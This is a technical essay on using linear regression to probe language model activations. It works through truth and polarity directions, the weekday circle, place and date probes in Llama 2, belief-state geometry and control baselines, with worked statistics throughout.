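Bürger and colleagues found t_G with a forward regression, then used their directions to build a lie detector that ends in a classifier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call the method a "truthfulness-polarity classifier" and group it with probes that map activations to labels, which describes the lie detector but not the regression used to find t_G. The difference between forward and backward regression matters when there are several features. In a forward regression, each coefficient is adjusted for the other columns, and this adjustment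 separates t_G from t_P when the data are unbalanced. In an ordinary backward regression with two target columns, each filter depends only on its own target, so adding τp as a target would not change the truth filter.

Their other objections also apply to forward fits. One is that the labels are based on human knowledge, which the model may not have learned, such as where Bissau is. If a share e of the labels doesn't match what the model has learned, and the errors are random and the labels balanced, the fitted vector keeps its direction but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so 10 per cent errors leave it at 80 per cent of its proper length. Errors that cluster in obscure topics can also change its direction.

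Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that a model may treat some statements, such as those about invented places, as neither true nor false. They found a separate signal for this class in 16 models. A forward regression can test the idea by using two columns to encode the three classes (true, false and neither). If truth is a single symmetrical axis, the mean activation for "neither" statements should lie halfway between the means for true and false statements.

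### Leaving out a feature

Suppose that a researcher had not thought of polarity and regressed the activations on truth alone. When a regression includes f but leaves out another feature g, the coefficient vector becomes

p_f + [cov(f, g) / var(f)] · p_g

where p_f and p_g are the vectors that a regression on both would give. The second term vanishes if the two features are uncorrelated.

Here the omitted column is τp. Let q be the share of affirmative statements, and let true and false statements be equally common within each polarity. Since τ² = 1, the covariance of τ with τp is simply the mean of p, which is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The regression on truth alone therefore gives

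t_G + (2q − 1)·t_P

If 80 per cent of the statements are affirmative, the result is t_G + 0.6·t_P. The researcher would then report a "truth direction" with a large component of t_P, whose meaning reverses in negated sentences.

The consequences for negated statements can be serious. In the extreme case of a dataset without negation, the fitted vector is t_G + t_P. The gap between true and false negated statements, measured as an inner product with this vector, is

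2(t_G − t_P)ᵀ(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The sign depends only on which vector is longer. If t_G is longer, the direction still ranks negated statements correctly, though with a smaller gap. If t_P is longer, it ranks them in reverse, and if the lengths are equal, it cannot separate them. For the mixed vector t_G + 0.6·t_P, if t_G and t_P are at right angles and equally long, the gap for negated statements is a quarter of the gap for affirmative ones.

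Vicidomini measured the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction had 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, and by the formula above, a negative value means that t_P was longer than t_G at that layer.

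Bürger and colleagues ran a version of this comparison by setting p to zero in their equation, which leaves a regression on truth alone. A direction fitted to affirmative statements about cities also worked for affirmative statements about science, but not for negated statements. After they added negated statements to the training data, the direction worked for both kinds. In a balanced dataset 2q − 1 is zero, so the regression recovers t_G even without the polarity column.

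### Features that occur together

Adding the missing column removes the bias but has a cost when the features are correlated. The fit must then attribute the shared variation to one feature or the other, and has only those prompts to go on in which the features disagree. The sampling variance of a coefficient increases by the factor

1 / (1 − r²)

where r² is the R² from predicting that feature from the other features. Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. In the truth example, r is the correlation between τ and τp, which is again 2q − 1.

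| Affirmative statements | Regression on truth alone | Variance inflation with both columns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | t_G | 1.0 |
| 80% | t_G + 0.6·t_P | 1.6 |
| 95% | t_G + 0.9·t_P | 5.3 |
| 100% | t_G + t_P | no unique solution |

These values are calculated from the equation, not measured. Moderate imbalance can be corrected with little loss of precision. At 80 per cent the standard errors grow by only a quarter, while leaving the column out would badly distort the direction. At 95 per cent the fit is unbiased but depends on only 50 negated statements in every 1,000. It still estimates the sum t_G + t_P precisely, and only the split between the two vectors is uncertain.

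Collinearity is harder to spot with more than two features, because one feature can be nearly a linear combination of several others without correlating highly with any one of them. For example, template, topic and negation together may almost determine sentence length. A researcher can check for this before running the model by regressing each feature on all the others, which requires only the labels. Writing more prompts that break the correlation is better than adding a ridge penalty to the forward regression, which would stabilise the coefficients by pulling them towards an arbitrary division of the shared effect.

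The product τp is also an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a regression on τ and p alone, "not" would shift true and false statements by the same vector. This regression would miss t_P completely in a balanced dataset, because τp is uncorrelated with both τ and p. With many features, there are too many products to include them all, and residuals are a good guide to which ones matter.

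Bürger and colleagues found signs of further interactions after removing the plane spanned by t_G and t_P from the training activations. Another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not transfer to other topics. They concluded that some features correlate with truth only within a topic. These features are interactions between truth and topic. Using equal numbers of statements from each topic keeps any one of them from dominating t_G.

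### Changes across layers and prompts

A regression at one layer describes only that layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance t_G and t_P each explained across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that Bürger and colleagues had studied at layer 12. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers t_G explained the larger share as t_P's declined.

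They also trained logistic regression probes on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated new affirmative statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements in nearly perfect reverse order, with an AUROC close to 0, and they began to work for both kinds only in the middle layers. This roughly matches the condition derived above, under which the order is reversed as long as t_P is the longer vector. That condition holds for patterns, and a probe's weights form a filter, so the match need not be exact.

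Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth. This limits what a fit at layer 12 can show, where the two vectors are about equally strong, but the equation can still describe other layers with vectors of different lengths. The earlier study found similar planes in several model families, each time at a single layer (between 12 and 16 where it reported the number).

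Prompt wording also had a large effect. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those found without it. A control with a matching last token gave consistent results, so the change from a full stop to a colon does not explain the difference. They also found that truth became decodable later for arithmetic than for simple facts. A study that claims a direction holds across instructions and tasks should therefore include instruction, task, and their products with truth as candidate features.

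### Explanation via Regression

In the truth study, the researchers knew which columns to include. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a forward regression to discover a representation whose form was not known in advance. The method, called Explanation via Regression, starts from a set of interpretable functions of the input, regresses the activations on them, and examines the residuals to find the next function to add.

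Engels and colleagues' main example was weekday arithmetic, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 prompts. Earlier tests had shown that the model computes the answer from these two inputs at the last token, in the second half of its layers. Engels and colleagues wanted to know what form the answer takes there, but the leading principal components of the activations showed no obvious structure.

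Regressing the layer 25 activations of Mistral 7B on one-hot codes for the starting day and the duration, then subtracting the fitted values, removed the variation due to those inputs. The top two principal components of the residuals then showed the seven possible answers in a clear circle, which that variation had hidden.

The method works so well here because the design includes every combination once. If α is the starting day and β the duration, the answer is γ = α + β, counted modulo 7. Each answer occurs exactly once with every starting day and once with every duration, so no function of γ has any correlation with a function of α alone or β alone. Subtracting the inputs cannot remove any of the circle. The circle's coordinates are pure interactions, as the identity

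cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

makes clear, with the days written as angles. If some combinations were missing, the inputs and the answer would be correlated, and the first regression would absorb part of the answer.

One-hot codes were also important because they let the regression fit any shape. A single column numbering the days from 0 to 6 would yield one direction, which would capture only a third of the variance of a perfectly regular circle. Once the circle is visible, two columns, cos(2πγ/7) and sin(2πγ/7), can replace the six indicator columns, and their coefficient vectors span the circle's plane. Other researchers have since fitted representations of numbers with a helix, which combines such circles with a straight line.

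Engels and colleagues then tried to explain the activations completely by adding functions one by one. To choose the next function, they drew a grid with the starting day on one axis and the duration on the other, and coloured each cell by the top three principal components of its residual. Errors that depend on one input appear as horizontal or vertical stripes, and errors that depend on the answer appear as diagonal stripes. Across layers 17 to 29, the circle for the answer gradually explained more of the variance.

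The label γ is the correct answer, but the model sometimes gives a different one. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly, and 13 of its 18 wrong answers were one day early, by a count from the paper's list of errors. Comparing the fit of the published regression with that of a regression on the model's own answers would show whether the activations track the correct answer or the model's.

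### The R² to expect from noise

With 49 prompts and a dozen columns, even meaningless features will explain part of the variance. The expected amount is easy to calculate. If one shuffles the activations among the n prompts and fits k independent columns plus an intercept, the average R² over all possible shuffles is exactly

k / (n − 1)

whatever the distribution of the activations and however many coordinates they have. The seven starting days need six columns and the seven durations another six, so the noise level for the two inputs is 12/48 = 0.25. The answer adds six more columns and raises it to 18/48 = 0.375. These baselines are calculated here from the design and do not appear in the paper.

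Engels and colleagues list the ten attention heads with the largest effect on the answer in a table. (An attention block consists of several heads, each of which copies its own selection of information between tokens.) For each head, they report the R² of its output with the two inputs as features, and again with the answer added. If the answer is irrelevant, its six columns should explain on average 6/36 of the variance left over by the inputs, since 36 of the 48 dimensions remain after fitting the inputs. The last column below gives this expected gain for seven of the heads listed for Mistral 7B on weekdays.

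| Layer and head | R², inputs | R², inputs and answer | Gain | Gain expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, head 13 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 18, head 30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 21, head 26 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 22, head 15 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 28, head 16 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 28, head 18 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 30, head 24 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

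For attention heads up to layer 22, adding the answer to the regression improves the fit about as much as adding random columns would. Their output depends on the inputs but not detectably on the answer. From layer 28 on, adding the answer improves the fit far more than random columns would. Engels and colleagues infer that the MLPs at the last token, rather than the attention heads, compute the answer, and that late heads only have access to the result.

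The claim that the answer adds almost nothing before layer 25 is too strong for the parallel task with months, which has 144 prompts. In one of the two month lists, adding the answer to the regression raises the fit for head 4 at layer 19 from 0.40 to 0.66, while noise alone would raise it by about 0.05. For this head, at least, the regression doesn't settle whether the answer is already present at layer 19.

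For the months, two heads at layer 28 have an R² below the noise level when only the inputs are used. The inputs give 0.13, while 22 random columns on 144 prompts would give 22/143, or about 0.15. These heads therefore carry no detectable information about either input separately. Adding the answer raises R² to 0.52.

The table probably contains a labelling error. Six of the ten heads listed for Mistral on weekdays also appear in the list for Llama 3 8B on months, and none appears in the list for Mistral on months, so the model names are likely swapped for one of the two tasks. This would not affect the comparison within each list, but reliably attributing a particular head to a particular model would require rerunning the analysis.

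"Noise" is a slightly odd word here, because a language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same prompt. The shuffling baseline represents all the other variation between prompts, including interactions that nobody has listed. Running the 49 prompts again would not reduce this variation, but using new wordings of the same questions would, and it would also test whether the circle depends on the template.

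### Whether the weekday circle is continuous

The starting day also lies on a circle. At many layers, the leading principal components of the activations at the day's token show the seven days in calendar order, without any regression. Engels and colleagues replaced the position on this circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously around the circle.

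Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this interpretation on Llama-3.1-8B and found instead that the days behaved like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 changed the model's output little near each day and quickly in between. Moving it at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change.

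They then tested whether anything in ordinary language corresponds to the space between two days. To test time of day, they used the sentence "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. Changing the time moved the activation, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

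Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the direction outside the circle that separates late from early times changed it by between one and two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation inwards from one of the two days towards the centre, rather than into the gap between them.

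Variation from a nuisance variable can hide the structure in activations, as a test on natural text shows. Gupta and colleagues collected almost 50,000 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day of the week. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre, and they seemed to fill the space between days. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the mean activation of the seven from each one. The typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together.

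These experiments cover only the circle for the day named in the prompt, and the circle for the answer could behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity to small changes may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state, and that weekdays are discrete, so a concept such as colour might give a different result. In regression, a good fit with sine and cosine columns supports the arrangement of the seven observed points, but it does not show that the points between them mean anything, because no prompt in the dataset has an intermediate value.

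### When a small R² matters

The R² of a forward regression divides the explained variance by the total variance across all coordinates, so most features of interest will look unimportant. In Bürger et al.'s study, the two principal components that nearly coincide with t_G and t_P account for only about 10 per cent of the variance of the raw activations. Truth and its product with polarity cannot explain much more than that, yet t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

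The earlier example of one informative coordinate among 4,096 still holds when the coordinates are noisy. Suppose every coordinate has independent noise of variance 1, and a feature coded ±1 shifts the activation by ±2 units along a single direction. The feature explains 4/4,100 of the variance, about 0.1 per cent, but its AUROC along that direction is above 0.99. Later layers can respond strongly to this direction if their weights are aligned with it, even when a topic feature with a hundred times the variance has no effect on them.

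R² also depends on the prompts. Adding more topics raises the total variance and lowers the R² for truth, even if t_G stays the same. When Bürger and colleagues removed the topic means and averaged the activations of true and false statements within each set, the same two components explained over 60 per cent of the remaining variance. It is therefore important to state which variation the denominator includes. For a single feature, the most informative figure is usually its share of the variance left after fitting the nuisance variables.

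A small R² does make the direction harder to estimate. Each coordinate's slope has some sampling error, and over thousands of coordinates the errors add up. For a single feature with a true R² of R², the squared length of the total error, relative to the squared length of the pattern, is about

(1 − R²) / (n·R²)

With an R² of 1 per cent and 100 prompts, the squared length of the error in the fitted vector is about equal to that of the true pattern, so the cosine between the fitted vector and the true pattern is only about 0.71. With 1,000 prompts the cosine rises to about 0.95. Collinearity multiplies the squared error by the variance inflation factor, so a feature that is both weak and correlated with others may need many thousands of prompts. A simple check is to fit the direction on two separate halves of the data and compute the cosine between the results. If the cosine is low, the feature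 may still have a real effect, but the dataset is too small to determine its direction.

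## Predicting input features from activations

A backward regression can fit noise much more easily than a forward regression because it fits all its weights jointly. The shuffling formula k/(n − 1) applies here too, with the coordinates as the predictors. On randomly shuffled labels, an unpenalised probe with 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 prompts reaches an average R² of 4,096/7,999, or about 0.51, on the prompts used to fit it. This noise is fairly easy to keep out of the score but harder to keep out of the direction.

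### The procedure

The target should be on a scale on which the activations are likely to change steadily. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) probed three open models for the size of numbers in web text, using the base-10 logarithm of each number, rounded down, so that 300 and 900 both count as 2. If the activations seem to follow a curve as the feature varies, the target can be a set of functions of the feature. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this for release dates, fitting smooth functions of the year together with the weights that predict them.

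Randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets is safe only if the prompts are unrelated. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the release dates of songs, films and books. They put all works by one creator on the same side of the split so that a probe could not predict the decade from the artist's identity. For places in New York City, they kept the buildings of one complex together. They also rewrote names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not name the state. Prompts from the same template should also stay on one side of the split, as in a forward regression.

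Researchers choose the penalty λ by cross-validation within the training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation is cheap for ridge regression, because one fit per value of λ is enough. The error on prompt i, had it been left out, is

eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where eᵢ is the ordinary error on that prompt and hᵢ is the weight of the prompt's own label in its prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned λ this way. The shortcut leaves out single prompts and not groups, so two songs by the same artist can still make a small penalty look better than it is. Leaving out whole groups is safer but takes more fits.

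The score is R² on the test prompts, which can be far below the training R². Bassi and Tomar's number probes had a training R² above 0.93 in all three models, but the models' best test R² values were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69. One probe of Gemma-2-9B had a training R² of 0.99 and a test R² of −2.92, so its squared error on the test prompts was almost four times what guessing the mean would give. That model's activations have 3,584 coordinates and the probe had 4,000 training tokens, so it had nearly enough weights to fit any labels, which is probably why it failed so badly.

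One can also constrain the probe by regressing the feature on only the top k principal components of the training activations. This removes the low-variance components entirely, while ridge regression only shrinks their contribution. Partial least squares instead chooses components by their covariance with the feature. Reporting held-out R² for several values of k shows whether the few directions where activations vary most are enough to predict the feature, or whether many are needed.

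### Place and time in Llama 2

In one of the most prominent uses of regression probes on language models, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, people and works, as well as newspaper headlines. They saved the activation at the last token of each input and fitted ridge probes to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. R² rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. The table's R² columns give results at 60 per cent of the model's depth.

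| Target | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Proximity error with block held out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
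| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Proximity error is the share of entities whose predicted position is closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position. Random guessing gives 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark introduced the measure because an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded American East Coast than in Siberia.

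Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units did little better than linear ones. For the 70B model, the largest gain in R² was from 0.911 to 0.926, on world places, and for New York the nonlinear probe did worse. The wording of the prompt mattered more in some cases. Asking the model for the location or date made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it by a smaller amount. For headlines, R² was higher when the probe used the activation at a full stop added after the last word.

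A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model does not represent geographic coordinates. If the activations contain a separate direction for membership of each country, the probe can learn each country's central latitude from its training labels and use it as the weight on that country's direction. The weighted sum then gives every town a latitude close to that of its country's centre.

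Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. The last column of the table shows the results. Predictions of dates hardly got worse. Predictions of places did get worse, though the errors stayed below chance level. When a whole country was missing from the training data, the probe put its towns in roughly the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, some covering regions larger than a country, could produce the same result.

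"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also held out whole types of entity, to check whether the model used different directions for the latitude of cities and of lakes. For world places, the regression's error on the 70B model's activations rose from 0.113 to 0.147. Entertainment was the exception, with a larger rise from 0.159 to 0.271. The regression still ranked works well within a held-out type, so the error came mainly from a shift in the average date, which differs between books, songs and films.

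When the probe used only the leading k principal components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster with k than R² did. A few components were enough to order the entities roughly, but predicting their actual coordinates took many more. Among single neurons with weights similar to the probe's, several had an input or output direction that tracked place or date by itself. One neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with release date. These neurons are more informative than the probe's weights alone because they came from training on next-token prediction, without researchers' labels.

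### Belief states in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose a setting in which theory predicts the target exactly, whereas nobody knows what a perfect representation of place names would look like. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that emits tokens while moving between states an observer cannot see. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C.

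An observer who knows the process can keep a belief b, a list of three probabilities, one per hidden state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′ = bTₓ / (sum of the entries of bTₓ)

where the matrix Tₓ lists the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. Starting from equal probabilities, an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that changes it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle, known as a simplex. The beliefs after all possible sequences form an intricate fractal within it.

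Shai and colleagues recorded the final-layer activation for every possible input and used ordinary least squares to regress the belief on that activation. The training data contained no beliefs, but the fitted map from the 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error fell during training as the network's predictions improved.

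To test whether the regression could produce such a detailed fractal from any high-dimensional cloud of points, they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted it again. The targets still formed the same fractal, but the new map sent all activations to the centre of the triangle. The noise formula predicts this result, because with 59,049 sequences of ten tokens and only 64 coordinates, chance explains about 0.1 per cent of the variance.

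The map also had a similar error when fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested on the other 80 per cent. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a random split puts many near-duplicates in both sets. The latest tokens dominate the belief in Mess3, so two sequences that differ only in their first token lead to almost the same belief and probably to similar activations.

Mess3 also makes it hard to tell whether a network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because each determines the other. From the published matrices, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659·b₁, where b₁ is the probability of the first state, and the same relation holds for the other tokens and states. A network that predicts the next token well must therefore have information equivalent to the belief, though not necessarily in linear form, since its output layer works with the logarithms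 of probabilities. Shai and colleagues' other process, RRXOR, makes the two easier to distinguish because many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token prediction. For RRXOR, the fitted geometry matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 and the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

For RRXOR, the fit worked only when the activations of all layers were joined into one vector, not for any single layer. Joining layers also multiplies the number of weights, which by itself can only lower the error on the data used for fitting, so shuffling the beliefs again at this larger size would be a useful control. The choice of site within a layer also matters. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that activations taken between the attention block and the MLP in Mess3 transformers form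 a different fractal, which does not match the beliefs.

Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) later studied transformers trained on several interacting agents. It replaced the belief about one agent within its subspace of the residual stream and compared the model's output with the Bayesian prediction for the new belief. It reports that researchers can edit the beliefs one agent at a time this way.

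### What each check rules out

Shuffling the labels shows what score the fitting procedure reaches when there is no relationship to find. The usual version, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), permutes only the training labels. The resulting score can differ from chance. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probed language models for two-way distinctions, shuffled fits scored as high as 0.585, so a score of 0.6 with the real labels would be weak evidence of a relationship on that task. A score well above the shuffled one rules out overfitting and unbalanced labels as explanations, but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the shortcut.

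A probe can take a shortcut by memorising a label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by recognising individual words. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

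On activations from ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed so far, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control. Selectivity was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The linear probe still memorised many of the control task's random labels. Restricting it to rank 10 lowered its control score to 64.0 per cent and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which is another name for a ridge penalty, also helped some probes, but dropout (randomly zeroing inputs during training) often did not, despite its popularity.

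*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a single random label. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model for the task only memorises each word's label. The objection is fair if one uses selectivity to measure how much linguistic information the model encodes, but the control task still measures how much the probe can memorise.

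Control tasks need some adapting for regression. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) predicts numerical statistics of short word sequences and gives each sequence a random value as the control. No sequence appears in both the training and the test set, so memorising cannot help the control probe. Each name appears only once in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, so assigning a random value to each name is the same as shuffling the labels. Properly splitting the data by entity already achieves most of what Hewitt and Liang's control was meant to do.

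A more useful control for such data preserves group structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifier probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do by recognising the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than that of the second control, so they had learnt more than position. Each control probe used the same penalty as its real counterpart for a fair comparison. The equivalent for place names would be to shuffle latitudes within each country.

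Probing an untrained network tests whether the score depends on anything the model learnt. Hewitt and Liang put randomly initialised layers on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second trained layer. However, selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random layers, so the probe on the random layers had relied more on recognising words. The number tasks in *Learning to Read Out* show the problem more clearly, because probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model was trained. The split kept each pair of numbers in one set, but individual numbers still occurred in both sets, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token.

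The last check is to measure how well one can predict the feature without the model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran Gurnee and Tegmark's place and death-year probes on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and kept the original split. Probes on these averages had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, depending on the embedding.

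Llama 2 does much better, but Barenholtz finds that its advantage comes mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Every representation he tried ordered the items within those groups poorly. He also tried embeddings with one vector per Wikipedia article, so that places with the same name get separate vectors. On the entities that have these vectors, the embeddings matched Llama-2-7B for death year but only the smaller Pythia-2.8B for coordinates. The country-membership explanation that Gurnee and Tegmark raised against their own result is therefore still a serious one.

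Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of baseline into a scale. The floor is the best R² obtainable from some simple part of the input, the ceiling is the best obtainable from all of it, and the probe's normalised score is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's R² can be normalised by calculating how far it lies between a floor and a ceiling. In a test on small transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, where both limits can be calculated, changing the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The data contained less information, but the model recovered about the same share of it, so the lower R² did not mean that the representation had got worse.

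For the 70B model, with Barenholtz's best embeddings as the floor and a ceiling of 1, the formula gives roughly (0.911 − 0.59)/0.41 = 0.78 for places and 0.62 for death years. These figures are only indicative, since the embeddings cover slightly fewer names. The embeddings also contain information from their own training corpus. A floor fitted only on the letters of each name would be lower and would instead measure how much can be predicted from spelling.

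### The weight on each principal component

A probe can pass all these checks and still give a misleading direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how the penalty affects this. They work along the principal components of the activations. As on the ridge path from filter to pattern, a component's weight w is its covariance with the feature divided by the sum of its variance σ² and the penalty. The loss here is a sum over n prompts and not an average, so the penalty enters as λ/n:

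w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the feature. Its covariance in a sample of n prompts is not exactly zero, but typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the feature's standard deviation. Without a penalty, one divides this by σ² and gets a typical weight of

σ_f / (σ√n)

The less the activation varies along a useless component, the more weight the component receives. An example with 8,000 prompts and σ_f = 1 shows how strong the effect is:

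| Component | σ | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Signal, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, the noise component gets more than four times the weight of the signal. It accounts for 95 per cent of the sum of the two squared weights, so the probe's direction is almost entirely noise. With λ = 10⁴, λ/n is 1.25, which is small compared with the signal's variance of 4 but much larger than the noise component's variance of 0.0001. The signal's weight is then about 2,000 times as large as the noise component's.

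The problem barely affects the predictions. A weight of 1.1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the prediction by only about 0.01, which adds 1/8,000 of the feature's variance to the error on new prompts. Each useless component adds this same fraction, 1/n, whatever its σ. A few such components can dominate the direction without visibly lowering R², and held-out predictions get substantially worse only when there are thousands of them.

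### Editing along the fitted direction

Emneby and colleagues tested the directions by editing activations in two models, the Mess3 transformer of Shai and colleagues and Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for birth year at the last token of a person's name in layer 8, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The prompt continued with "was born in 19", so the model's next token gave the decade. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9.

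In Llama they used an interchange intervention. For a base person, a source person and a unit direction v, they added

(vᵀa_source − vᵀa_base)·v

to the base activation, which gives it the source's coordinate along v. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the source's true decade. In the Mess3 model they moved the activation by the smallest amount that would change the probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the output with the correct prediction for that belief.

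The reference method was Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the outcomes of interventions. It starts from a random direction, performs interchanges along it, measures how far the output is from what the source's value implies, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to reduce this error. It does not predict the feature from activations. For Mess3, where the beliefs take up a plane, DAS learnt a rotation of the activation space and interchanged two of the rotated coordinates.

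| Model and direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge, λ = 10⁴ | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

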